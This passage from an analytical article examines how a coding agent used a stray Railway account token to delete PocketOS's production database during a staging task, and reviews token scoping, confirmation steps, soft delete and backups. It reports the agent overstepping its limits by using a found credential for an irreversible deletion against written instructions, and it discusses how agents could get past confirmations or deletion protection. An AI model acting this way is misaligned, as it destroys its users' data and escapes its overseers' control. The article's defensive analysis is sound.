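The token the agent found was a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. Railway looks up the token, finds the associated account and permissions, and carries out the request if the permissions allow it.

Railway therefore had no reliable way to know that an agent had sent the request. A person, a script and a language model would all have sent the same string. Railway could probably also see the sender's network address and the program's name, but the agent was using curl, a common developer tool, on a PocketOS machine. Abdelwahab wrote that the API treated the request like one from Railway's own command-line program or from a CI pipeline, an automated system that tests and releases code.

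Some services tie a token to a cryptographic key on one computer, so a thief can't use it from another computer. That would probably not have helped PocketOS, because the agent was already on the computer where the token was stored.

### Least privilege

The usual safeguard is the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) recommends it as a design principle for secure systems, mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, and the PocketOS deletion was an accident of this kind.

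A token's scope is the set of resources and operations it permits. Crane's token was meant only for custom domains, the web addresses where people reach a service. Railway's command for adding a domain attaches an address to one service and returns the DNS records, the public entries that direct the address there. If the token had been limited to this job, the agent could at worst have made PocketOS's services unreachable at their usual addresses until someone restored the entries.

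Some other hosting companies offer tokens this narrow. DigitalOcean's *domain:delete* describes a scope that permits deleting domains and domain records, and requires only the matching permission to view them. Akamai's *Delete a volume* says a token for its Linode service needs a scope for changing volumes to delete one, and Northflank's *Delete volume* lists deletion as a separate permission. Customers can still give a token more access than it needs, but they can also create a token for domains that has no access to storage.

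### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses privileges it holds for another purpose. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who ran Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. One customer entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

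The compiler was acting on the authority of both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Tymshare had deliberately given the compiler its permission, and the customer picked the file that the compiler overwrote. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, found the token itself and picked its own target. Nobody used the agent to reach something they couldn't reach themselves, so it was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The term fits prompt injection much better, because there an outsider does use the agent to get access they don't have.

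Hardy's diagnosis still applies to Railway's API. He objected that the compiler received the file's name through one mechanism and permission to write to it through another. The deletion request likewise used an identifier to select the volume and a token to authorize the deletion, and the token worked for any volume in the account.

Hardy's solution was the capability, which both identifies a single object and authorizes its holder to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" for the object named in it. If the agent had held only a capability for the staging volume, it could not have deleted a separate production volume by using the wrong identifier. But if staging and production shared one volume, as Railway's design allows, the capability would have covered both.

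Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. Similarly, storing the token in a file was a modest risk while only PocketOS's developers and their scripts used it. The risk grew once the company ran an agent on the same machine, because the agent could open any file and choose its own commands.

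### Could PocketOS have restricted the token?

Crane and Railway seem to contradict each other about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four kinds of credential: account tokens, which are the broadest, workspace tokens, project tokens and OAuth. PocketOS's token had account scope, but he wrote that "the right scope existed".

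Both are partly right, because a scope can limit where a token works or what it can do there. Railway's three kinds of API token differ only in where they work. An account token works everywhere its owner has access, a workspace token works in one workspace (Railway's term for an organization's area), and a project token works in one environment of one project. So Crane was wrong about environments but right that he could not have created a token that only managed domains.

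The fourth kind, OAuth, is a standard way for a user to give an application limited access without handing over a password or key. It does restrict what the application can do, but only by broad level. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin levels, and the user picks which workspaces or projects to share. The levels correspond to Railway's user roles. According to Railway's *Workspaces*, only an admin may delete a volume, while a member may create one and change a service's settings.

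Railway's ordinary tokens skip the check that enforces these levels. In 2026, a customer called brezzy1337 reported in *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* that his program could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee explained that he must be using an OAuth token without admin level, since personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely". So Railway already had software that could refuse a deletion based on a token's scope, but did not apply it to tokens like PocketOS's.

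A personal token's permissions depend on its owner's role. When mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token in *API Token Read Only Access*, the reply was that API tokens should inherit the user's access to the workspace. Railway's *Access groups* says a workspace token instead acts as the workspace itself, and advises customers to treat it as equivalent to admin access.

This makes it possible to estimate which credentials could have deleted the production volume. The table is based on Railway's documentation as of early December 2026, and some roles may have worked differently in April.

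| Credential | Where it works | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token created by an admin | Everywhere that person has access | Yes; PocketOS's token had this scope |
| Account token created by a member | Everywhere that person has access | Probably not, because members may not delete volumes |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
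| Project token for production | One project's production environment | Probably yes |
| Project token for staging | One project's staging environment | It should not have, but this is uncertain if both environments shared a volume |
| OAuth token at viewer or member level | Workspaces or projects the user picked | Probably not |
| OAuth token at admin level | Workspaces or projects the user picked | Yes, if the user was an admin and shared production |

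The evidence on project tokens comes mainly from a customer, 0xsikipon, who reported in September in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that they could create and delete volumes but not rename them. He thought renaming failed because the request contains only the volume's identifier, which leaves Railway with no environment to check the token against. But a request to delete a volume also contains only its identifier, so by that reasoning deletion should have failed too. It is unclear how Railway checks a project token before deleting a volume, or what it would do with a staging token if the volume also served production.

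A narrower token probably wouldn't have saved the database, which weakens Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed. PocketOS's customers presumably reached its live software at the custom domains, so a token for managing those domains had to work in production. The narrowest API token for that was a project token for production, which would have kept the agent away from PocketOS's other projects but could probably still have deleted the production volume.

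PocketOS could have created a safer token, though the way to do it wasn't obvious. Crane could have invited a second user as a member, at no extra charge under Railway's current terms, and created the token from that user's account. That token could probably have changed a service's domains but not deleted its volume. An OAuth token at member level would have offered similar protection, but PocketOS would have had to register an application with Railway and run a login process just to manage its own domains.

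### How customers ended up with broad tokens

Crane also complained that nothing warned him how much the token could do, and Abdelwahab largely conceded this. Railway (2026) had described the difficulty three months before the deletion, when it announced its OAuth login on 30 January. It said users of outside platforms had until then needed to create a token with the right scope, paste it in, and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

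Customers' questions on Railway's forum show how this happened. Earlier in 2026, jjao, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, could not get a workspace token to work with the command-line program. He learned that he needed an account token, which he had to create by leaving the workspace field blank. He called this "slightly unintuitive" and wrote that he had not known the two kinds were different. A customer who left that field blank would have created the most powerful token Railway offers, possibly without realizing it.

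Some customers tried to use a narrow token but gave up or were advised to use a broader one. In *API key with restricted scope?*, about two years before the deletion, a customer called pascal tried to use a token limited to one project, but Railway's API kept rejecting it. Railway's staff couldn't reproduce the problem and told him to use an account token. He then worked out that project tokens need a different header, which the documentation did not mention, and Railway accepted his correction. In August 2026, a contributor called lofimit advised in *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations* that some changes to a service's settings still require the broader workspace token.

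Crane wrote that customers had been asking for scoped tokens "for years", which is roughly right if he meant tokens limited by operation. Around May 2025, bfkazmierczak asked for tokens that could not perform destructive actions in *Feature Request*, and a copy of the thread from early 2026 shows no replies. After the deletion, a customer in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, called the scope of the existing tokens "pretty dangerous". Another replied that anyone who didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. That reply concerns whether PocketOS should have known better more than how the token worked.

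### The gap between mandate and authority

The agent at PocketOS could do far more than anyone had asked it to do. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) distinguishes an agent's effective authority from its mandate. Effective authority is everything the agent can do with its tools, credentials and network access, except actions that software reliably blocks. The mandate comes from the user's instructions, the organization's policies and any approved exceptions.

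According to Crane, the agent was assigned a routine task in staging on 24 April. But it could also delete anything in PocketOS's Railway account, because it could run commands and read the file containing the token. It had that ability whenever it ran with access to the file, even if it never opened the file.

Salomon and colleagues propose that security teams record such a gap as a vulnerability before anything goes wrong. The title of their paper refers to the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws in particular products. A CVE entry usually leads to a software update, but no update fixes a situation in which every component works as its maker intended and the combination is dangerous. Their definition has four conditions:

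1. The arrangement lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to a kind of task that the organization approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
4. That effect goes beyond the mandate, or lacks a check that should come first, or would be too hard to trace afterwards.

If Crane's account is correct, PocketOS met all of these conditions: the token was long-lived, work in staging was routine, and the agent could delete production data although nobody had asked it to.

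The paper's main example ended better. Three developers on one team had turned off the approval prompts in their coding agents because the interruptions slowed them down, and their machines held credentials for production databases. While debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. The developers had just created both tables as temporary ones and intended to rebuild them, so no production data was lost. But nothing in the setup would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

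For this reason, the paper argues against treating each dangerous command as a separate problem. If PocketOS had only blocked volumeDelete, an agent with the same token might still have deleted a service or a whole project later. The team in the example would do better to give its agents read-only access to production by default, temporarily grant more when a task requires it, and demand separate authorization before an agent changes the structure of a production database.

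The idea is useful, though the researchers acknowledge that excessive permissions are an old problem and only the way of recording them is new. All three researchers work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. They don't estimate how common such gaps are, and outsiders can't check their example because the records are confidential. An agent's mandate can also be hard to establish after the fact, as the missing prompts at PocketOS show.

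### Remedies and their costs

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, calls this kind of problem "excessive agency". According to Salomon and colleagues, the OWASP entry attributes it to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The entry recommends least privilege, confirmation of high-impact actions and "complete mediation", which means checking every attempt to use a resource against the rules. Railway did check the token on 24 April, but the check was of little use because the token permitted nearly everything.

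The simplest precaution is to keep secrets out of files that an agent can read. A company can store them in a separate program that releases them on request. But an agent that runs commands with the developer's permissions may be able to request them too, unless the program requires a password or fingerprint each time. Requiring one is a nuisance for the developer and doesn't work for scripts that run unattended.

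Credentials that expire quickly would have helped more in this case, because the agent used an old token that someone had left on disk. Railway's OAuth access tokens last an hour, so one created for an earlier job on the domains would have expired before the agent found it. A token can still be misused within that hour. A person normally has to approve access in a browser, but applications that need longer access can request a refresh token, which lets them obtain new access tokens without asking again. If a developer stores the refresh token in a file, much of the original risk returns.

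Another proposal is to give each agent its own identity. Saltzer and Schroeder call whoever receives permissions in a computer system a "principal" and describe the principal as the unit of accountability. The PocketOS agent was not a principal at Railway, which could identify only the account behind the token. If each agent has its own account, a company can give agents fewer rights than its developers have, cut off each agent's access separately, and see later which agent did what. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on identity and authorization for agents. According to Salomon and colleagues, it emphasizes identifying agents, authorizing them and auditing their actions, but as a draft it is not binding.

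Separate identities mean more accounts to manage, and they only work if the agent can't reach anyone else's credentials. If PocketOS had given its agent a limited account but left Crane's token in the file, the agent could still have used the token to delete the database, and Railway would have attributed the deletion to Crane's account.

Salomon and colleagues also cite proposals to grant permissions only for the operations a task needs. This would come closest to least privilege, but someone has to work out the operations in advance. That is difficult when an agent is looking for the cause of a failed login, because the repair depends on what it finds.

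### Railway's remote MCP server

Railway's own answer was a new way for agents to connect, through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server at mcp.railway.com. MCP is a standard for giving AI applications access to outside tools. An agent connected to the server chooses from a list of tools that each do one defined thing, so it doesn't have to write its own API requests. Crane noted that Railway had promoted the server on 23 April, the day before the deletion. He warned other customers against it because he believed it used the same authorization model as his token.

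He was only partly right. In the launch post, *Better Rails for Agents*, De Arkland explained that the user approves the connection in a browser, picks which workspaces and projects to share, and can withdraw access at any time. The agent doesn't need a token stored on disk. But De Arkland wrote that the server shared "one permission model" with the rest of Railway, and none of these controls limits an agent to a single operation such as adding a domain.

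The server launched with seven tools, none of which deleted a volume directly. One passed plain-language requests to Railway's own AI agent, which, as Railway explained in May, had a much broader set of tools. Another applied pending changes, and Abdelwahab's post gives removing a database as an example. Railway labelled both tools as destructive, but the program that connected to the server determined whether the user was asked to confirm. Abdelwahab therefore went too far in saying that a fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

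The server alone would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion either. The agent sent its request with curl, which it could still have used when connected to an MCP server. PocketOS would also have had to delete its old tokens.

### What agents can do at Railway now

Some of this protection is now optional. By early December, Railway had switched the default to a connection that goes through the command-line program and reuses the developer's existing login. Users of that connection don't choose which projects to share, though they can still use the OAuth method instead. De Arkland had planned to reduce the number of tools, partly because models choose less well from long lists. There are now about sixty, including one that deletes backups. The server still rejects project tokens, the narrowest kind, because it has to identify the responsible user for billing and audit records.

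An agent may no longer need to find a token. Railway's instructions for AI agents recommend its command-line program to any agent working on a user's machine, and the program stores the user's login session on that machine. A newer command, `railway api`, runs any API request the user or agent writes, with the permissions of that login. If the user is an admin, the agent can presumably delete a production volume this way, though Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting it.

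Railway's token options are the same as in April. Its *Public API* describes account, workspace and project tokens, along with OAuth, but still gives no way to limit an API token to particular operations. It does say that an account token has the broadest scope, can do anything its owner can, and should not be shared.

In August, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token because he feared an agent might delete his production data. The accepted answer was that Railway has none. It suggested the MCP server and written instructions telling the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive. But PocketOS's agent already had written instructions against destructive actions when it deleted the database.

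## Deletion by API without confirmation or undo

Before the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway carried out deletions sent through its API immediately, without asking for confirmation or allowing an undo. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of losing his database, so a 48-hour undo period would very likely have let him restore it that afternoon.

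### Two routes to the same deletion

Abdelwahab described the delay in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an engineering post from before the incident. Removing a volume in the dashboard creates a staged change, which takes effect only when the user deploys it. Railway's server then checks that the user has access to the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and enter a two-factor code if the account has two-factor authentication set up. The server schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators, who can cancel it. If nobody does, the server destroys the storage.

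The post includes simplified code for the function that deletes volumes. The function deletes a volume immediately if its delay setting is off, or if the request lacks a user or the identifier of a staged change. Abdelwahab wrote that this allowed for "direct cleanup" as well as delayed deletion. A volumeDelete request involves no staged change, which is probably why the deletion was immediate, though Railway hasn't confirmed this.

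In the code, a dashboard deletion, unlike volumeDelete, includes an environment's identifier as well as the volume's, and the server looks up the volume's instance in that environment. If PocketOS's production and staging environments shared a volume, deleting it from staging in the dashboard would probably have left the production data intact. In that case, the agent's guess that the deletion would affect only staging would have been right for the dashboard but wrong for the API.

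Abdelwahab opened that post by arguing that tools are to blame for accidental deletion and that it "isn't a skill issue". He promised Railway's customers a 48-hour grace period but didn't mention that it excluded deletions made through the API.

### Railway's reasons and Cooper's replies

After the incident, Abdelwahab described the API's behavior as a contract in which Railway carries out the commands that an authenticated program sends. Automated release systems and deployment scripts rely on this. A script might create a temporary database to test each code change and delete it afterwards, many times a day, with nobody there to confirm each deletion.

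This is a good argument against a confirmation step, but not a reason to make the deletion final. A script that cleans up test volumes needs Railway to accept the command, but the data rarely has to disappear immediately. Railway added the delay to the API within four days of the incident, so the contract evidently didn't prevent this. Abdelwahab called the route the agent used "legacy", which suggests that Railway had improved the dashboard but had not yet updated the API. Railway has not said in its statements whether it left the delay out of the API on purpose.

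Other storage suppliers differ on whether a deleted volume can be recovered. Akamai warns that deleting a volume on its Linode service "cannot be undone". NetApp, which makes storage systems, by default keeps a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours. Like Akamai, Railway made API deletions final, but its customers had more reason than Akamai's to expect an undo because Railway's dashboard had one.

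Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, seemed surprised at first. By Crane's account, he replied on X that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had "evals for this", meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. Railway runs evals on its own AI agent, which leaves destructive changes for the user to review, so Cooper may have assumed that Railway's agent had deleted the database. Those tests would not have stopped another company's agent from calling the API directly.

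Cooper later defended the API's behavior. *Help! Nobody (Cursor Running Opus Agent) Just Burned PocketOS to the Ground*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, paraphrases him as saying that Railway honors a delete request from anyone who authenticates. Abdelwahab said much the same.

The two replies are compatible if Cooper first meant that the product should not allow this, but as a statement of fact, his first reply was wrong. He was aware of the general danger. In *Railway*, a Latent Space podcast interview recorded before 19 May, he said that an AI agent working freely on production systems without safe ways to copy volumes is "going to nuke your production database". It is unclear whether he said this before or after the deletion.

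### The deletion of 13 April

Another Railway customer, antjanlaban, had already lost production data to the same command. Two volumes were attached to one PostgreSQL service at the same folder, which kept the database from starting. At about 20:40 UTC on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban deleted the wrong one. The customer then asked Railway for any backup from before the deletion, even a snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure.

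A Railway employee, sam-a, replied that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". The 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, and the API "bypasses this safeguard". Sam-a also quoted a warning in Railway's API documentation that the command would permanently delete the volume and its data. The thread doesn't show the exact date of the reply, but sam-a was describing the API as it worked before Railway changed it in late April. A customer had therefore lost production data to this behavior before the PocketOS agent sent its request, and Railway had very probably documented it by then.

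The warning would not have prevented either mistake. Someone who believes they have picked the right volume expects its data to disappear.

Railway announced its fix on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026) and presented the problem mainly as one of agents. "A human hesitates before a bad command," the company wrote, while an agent "calls the next tool". But nothing in antjanlaban's earlier report suggests that an agent took part. Railway credited the fix to the PocketOS case and didn't mention the earlier one.

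Sam-a's reply also did not answer the question about infrastructure snapshots. On 28 April, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up their own. It is unknown whether antjanlaban ever got the data back, since the thread ends there and Railway's system closed it automatically.

### Safeguards and whether an agent could get past them

Crane demanded that destructive operations require confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent". His suggestions included typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name doesn't meet his own requirement, because if volumeDelete had required it, the agent could have listed the volumes through the API and copied the name. Seeing the list might have made the agent notice its mistake, but volume names aren't always informative. Antjanlaban's production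 volume, for example, was called postgres-volume-vnwG.

Railway's command-line program normally asks the user to confirm before it deletes a volume, but software can easily skip this step with the `--yes` option. The program blocks AI agents from deleting even a single file inside a volume and requires a person to do it. The documentation mentions no such restriction on deleting the whole volume, perhaps because Railway can now undo that.

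A more useful field would require the sender to name the environment. By its own account, the PocketOS agent thought it was deleting a staging volume. If it had needed to write "staging" in the request, Railway could have checked this against its records and refused. The agent could still have changed the word to "production" and tried again, but by then it would have known what it was deleting. Customers would have to update their scripts once, and the scripts could then run unattended as before.

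Approval through a separate channel, such as a code from an administrator's phone, would be much harder for an agent to bypass. Email is weaker, because some agents can read their user's inbox. Railway's command-line program now has an option for entering a login code when deleting a volume. A script running at night can't supply a code from a phone, but if Railway exempted the tokens that scripts use, an agent that found one could delete a volume without approval. People also tire of repeated approval requests. Cooper told Latent Space that agents need to know when to call for a person, or the system "becomes an interrupt factory".

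Deletion protection is a setting on a volume that makes the provider refuse every request to delete it. Google and Amazon both offer this for their managed databases. It interferes very little with automation, because customers can protect production volumes and leave test volumes unprotected. But the API can often change this setting too, so an agent with a token as broad as PocketOS's could turn protection off and repeat the request. An agent that had only mixed up two volumes might stop when the provider refused, though Opus 4.6 had a record of working around obstacles in Anthropic's tests. The setting protects better if turning it off requires a separate permission or a code from a phone. Railway's API documentation describes a lock that keeps a backup from expiring, but no lock for a volume.

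Soft delete, which Railway chose, accepts an agent's deletion request without a check and gives people time to reverse it. At Railway, the agent can't shorten that window. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) asked Railway to remove a volume directly on its servers. The automated reply was that the window "cannot be shortened" and that staff could not speed it up.

Keeping deleted data could in principle conflict with a legal duty to erase it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must erase a person's data "without undue delay" after a valid request, and normally has up to a month to tell them what it has done. An extra two days would rarely matter, but it could be a problem for a company that has uploaded someone else's records by mistake or has agreed in a contract to destroy data by a certain day. The other safeguards avoid this problem because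 they don't keep any data after a deletion.

### The 48-hour delay in practice

Railway had changed the API by 28 April so that a volumeDelete request now starts the same 48-hour wait as a deletion in the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups. An agent with the same token could still delete a production volume and probably take the service down, but an administrator could now get the data back with a link in an email, without waiting for Railway to search its own backups. Tom's Hardware overstated the change when it reported that the agent's action was "no longer possible".

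Customers' reports suggest that the delay works. In August, meirelon sent volumeDelete directly to the API, and Railway kept the volume for 48 hours. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a customer asked for help on 5 May, a few minutes after deleting a production volume. The reply pointed to a restoration link that Railway had already emailed.

The delay has also confused some customers. Meirelon's request returned "true", but the volume still appeared in the list, so the customer assumed that the deletion had failed and kept trying other ways to delete it. Alfer-svg made six attempts for the same reason. A script that deletes a volume and then checks that it is gone could also wrongly treat the deletion as failed. Meirelon suggested that the success message should say that the volume is queued for deletion.

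Deleted volumes also continue to take up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan couldn't reinstall a service in May because the old volume still counted toward the plan's limit.

Restoring a volume only works if the customer uses the emailed link. In July, a customer tried to recover a development database they had accidentally deleted by attaching its volume to another service, as they described in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026). The command-line program reported success, but the volume stayed frozen, and the customer lost the data. In August, egartei5 wrote in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume* that a website was running again on a reattached production volume, but Railway was still due to destroy the volume on 12 August. The reply directed the customer to the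 emailed link.

The undo also depends on someone noticing the loss in time. The agent deleted PocketOS's database on a Friday afternoon, so the 48 hours would have ended on Sunday afternoon. That would have been long enough to notice the loss of a database that rental firms used all day. But if the agent had deleted an archive that nobody opened until Monday, the data could have been permanently lost by then, unless an administrator read the email over the weekend.

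### Databases erased inside an intact volume

The 48-hour delay applies only to deleting a volume, so it doesn't help if someone erases the database and leaves the volume in place. Developers work with databases in SQL, a language that includes commands for deleting tables. DROP SCHEMA with the option CASCADE removes a whole group of tables and everything that depends on them.

Another Railway customer lost production data on about 5 May. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported losing the bookings, customer details and financial records of a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada. The customer didn't say who or what had run the command. They cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received.

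The reply was that the two cases were "very different scenarios". Deleting a volume is an event in Railway's infrastructure, for which the company keeps safeguards, while an SQL command is a valid action by the user inside a working database. This explains what Railway offers, but recovery would still be technically possible from any copy of the disk made before the command, since it would contain the tables. The customer accepted the answer and began rebuilding the data from the database's log of changes, but added that the PocketOS post "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does".

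Abdelwahab wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is fair if he meant immediate deletion by volumeDelete, but customers continued to lose databases in other ways. nouvic (2026), in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, reported that something had apparently wiped a database with more than 200 users around 27 April. In August, another customer lost production data after entering the production database's address where a database tool expected a scratch database that it could erase (*data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* (2026)). Railway offered neither customer a snapshot to restore from.

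An agent could erase a database without finding a stray token. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, one command in Railway's command-line program opens a connection to the database and prints the user name and password. An agent that can use a developer's login could run that command and then send any SQL to the database.

On 15 May, Railway (2026) opened early access to a feature that can reverse this kind of loss. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes how a PostgreSQL database continuously copies its log of changes to separate storage, and also saves a full backup there each week and a smaller one each day. The customer picks a moment from roughly the past four weeks. Railway then builds a second database from the last backup before that moment and replays the logged changes up to the chosen point. The original database keeps running during this process.

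With this feature on, docrocket-mad could have gone back to the minute before the tables disappeared. But customers have to turn it on, and it can't recover anything from before its first backup. They pay for the storage and network traffic, typically a few gigabytes of compressed log a day for a busy database. Turning the feature off for a single database deletes the stored copies unless the customer edits the staged change before deploying it, and an agent with enough access could also deploy the change that deletes them.

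## Backups stored with the data they protect

Crane also complained that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, leaving him with only "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as a backup.

### Backups and snapshots

A copy of data is a backup only against failures that destroy the original but not the copy. A copy on the same disk helps if someone deletes the wrong customer record, but not if the disk fails or is erased.

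A snapshot records a volume's contents at one moment. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company's volume backups are "copy-on-write", a technique that avoids duplicating the whole volume. The snapshot and the live volume share all the data that hasn't changed, and the storage system sets aside an old piece of data only when something overwrites it. This makes snapshots fast and cheap, but most of a recent snapshot is then the same physical data as the original.

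Some providers use the word "backup" more strictly. Google Cloud's *About backups* defines it as a copy "stored independently from the volume". The first backup sends all of the volume's data to a separate vault, and a customer who loses the volume can restore the data to a new volume.

Crane overstated the problem when he wrote that a snapshot on the same volume protects against "zero failure modes that actually matter". A recent snapshot would have let docrocket-mad, the customer who lost a company's bookings to a DROP SCHEMA command, recover them, because the volume stayed intact. Crane's volume was itself deleted, so a snapshot could have helped him only if it survived that deletion.

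### What happened to PocketOS's backups

Crane based his claim on one sentence in Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". That sentence doesn't establish where Railway stores the backups, but his claim is plausible because copy-on-write snapshots are normally kept in the same storage system as the original.

Abdelwahab explained the loss differently. He said the API had performed a "cascading delete", which deletes a record and the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable in the UI". He seems to have meant that Railway's system lost its list of the backups while the data itself remained, though he didn't say so outright. He didn't deny that the backups shared the volume's storage.

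Soon after the incident, a customer asked how to protect production data (document8n, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*). Someone apparently on Railway's staff replied that the company was "decoupling backups from volumes so a deletion can't take them with it". This comes close to conceding Crane's point. Another customer asked where Railway keeps its volume backups (char-perc, in *Backup security / reliability*) and was told that the company would not discuss its internal infrastructure publicly.

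Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for events such as hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab did not say that Railway had used them for PocketOS, although a customer, docrocket-mad, read his post that way. The reply to that customer mentioned "a snapshot, in this case". *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) cites posts by Crane and Cooper for the statement that the data came from the provider's own backups. The disaster backups are therefore the most likely source of the restored data. But Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had "all their data" back, so either the backup was very recent or Railway recovered the deleted volume from its disks.

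Crane was right that the deletion left him with no recent backup he could restore himself, which is what mattered most to a customer. The three-month-old copy he fell back on had presumably been stored elsewhere. He was wrong that the newer data was gone. Nothing published shows whether his backups were physically on the same volume as the production data.

He had little reason to count on the disaster backups, because Railway's support had told another customer that they did not exist. On 14 April, ten days before the deletion, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, reported losing three months of production data and asked about infrastructure-level backups. Railway's automated support answered, "We do not have infrastructure-level snapshots beyond what you configure". In September a customer with empty production tables received a similar answer (pernorrgren, in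 *Volume data loss*). The support system may have lacked information about the disaster backups, or Railway may not use them for mistakes inside a working volume. Either way, customers can't plan on recovering data from these backups, because Railway decides when to use them.

Well before the incident, a customer, tlonny, wrote in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* that they often wiped test volumes and feared accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too. ScyllaDB, which sells a hosted database, also used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster. It now keeps them afterward for a day by default and for up to 60 days on request.

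Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well as volumes, but in early December its documentation still warned that wiping a volume, which erases its contents but keeps the volume, deletes all its backups. A customer who had replaced a production volume in May (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*) was told that the 48-hour window applied only if they had deleted the old volume rather than wiped it.

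### The 3-2-1 rule

The reply to document8n also recommended the 3-2-1 rule, a common backup guideline that calls for three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. The third copy is there in case the second is unusable. Using two kinds of storage makes it less likely that one defect will destroy every copy, and the off-site copy survives a fire or flood at the main site.

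For backups held with a cloud provider, distance matters less than who can delete them, because one access token can sometimes delete copies in different cities. A useful off-site copy of PocketOS's data would have been in a separate account, with credentials that the agent couldn't find on a developer's machine.

Keeping a backup with a second provider can also help. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it had not also kept a backup with another company. Google's copies in other regions did not protect the data. A note added later reports that Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, and took Railway offline. Customers who kept all their copies at Railway presumably could not reach any of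 them during that outage.

The customer document8n thought it excessive to "setup and monitor an additional backend provider to backup my backend provider" and considered using a storage bucket in the same Railway project instead. An apparent staff member replied that this is convenient but "not a real backup if something takes the whole project down".

### How much data each kind of copy would save

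After a deletion, a company loses roughly everything recorded since its newest surviving copy:

records lost ≈ records per hour × age of the newest surviving copy in hours

Suppose a rental platform takes ten bookings an hour, day and night, and an agent deletes its database at 4 p.m. on 24 April, leaving a three-month-old copy. The rate and the time are invented, but PocketOS did have a copy that old at first.

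| Newest surviving copy | Age at the deletion | Bookings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from 24 January | 90 days | About 21,600 |
| Daily copy made at 3 a.m. | 13 hours | About 130 |
| Continuously archived log, at most one minute behind | Up to 1 minute | Probably none |

The last row corresponds to the point-in-time recovery that Railway now offers. With a delay of one minute, the company would have at most about a one-in-six chance of losing a booking.

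A daily snapshot doesn't limit data loss if it is deleted along with the volume. A company could make one every night and still lose three months of bookings if its only other copy was three months old. Even when snapshots survived, customers could lose some data. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery for PostgreSQL*, which announced plans for continuous archiving around the time of the incident, put the possible loss with snapshots at "hours or even a full day".

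### The options Railway documents now

Railway's current guide to protecting a PostgreSQL database describes three layers of protection and recommends all of them for production. The first is the volume backup. Customers can schedule daily backups, which Railway keeps for 6 days, weekly backups, which it keeps for about a month, and monthly backups, which it keeps for about three months. They can restore a volume backup only into the same project and environment. Manual backups are limited to half the volume's capacity.

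The second layer is point-in-time recovery, which became generally available for MySQL databases in October (Railway's *Changelog #0310*, 2026). The third is a logical dump, a file of the database's tables and rows that the customer can load into a database anywhere.

The table shows which failures each kind of copy should survive, according to the documentation. Deleting a project or a volume takes effect after 48 hours.

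| Failure | Volume backup | Point-in-time archive | Dump in the same project | Dump with another provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone drops a table | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone wipes the volume | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Someone deletes the volume | For 48 hours | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Someone deletes the project | For 48 hours | For 48 hours | For 48 hours | Yes |
| Railway is offline | No | No | No | Yes |

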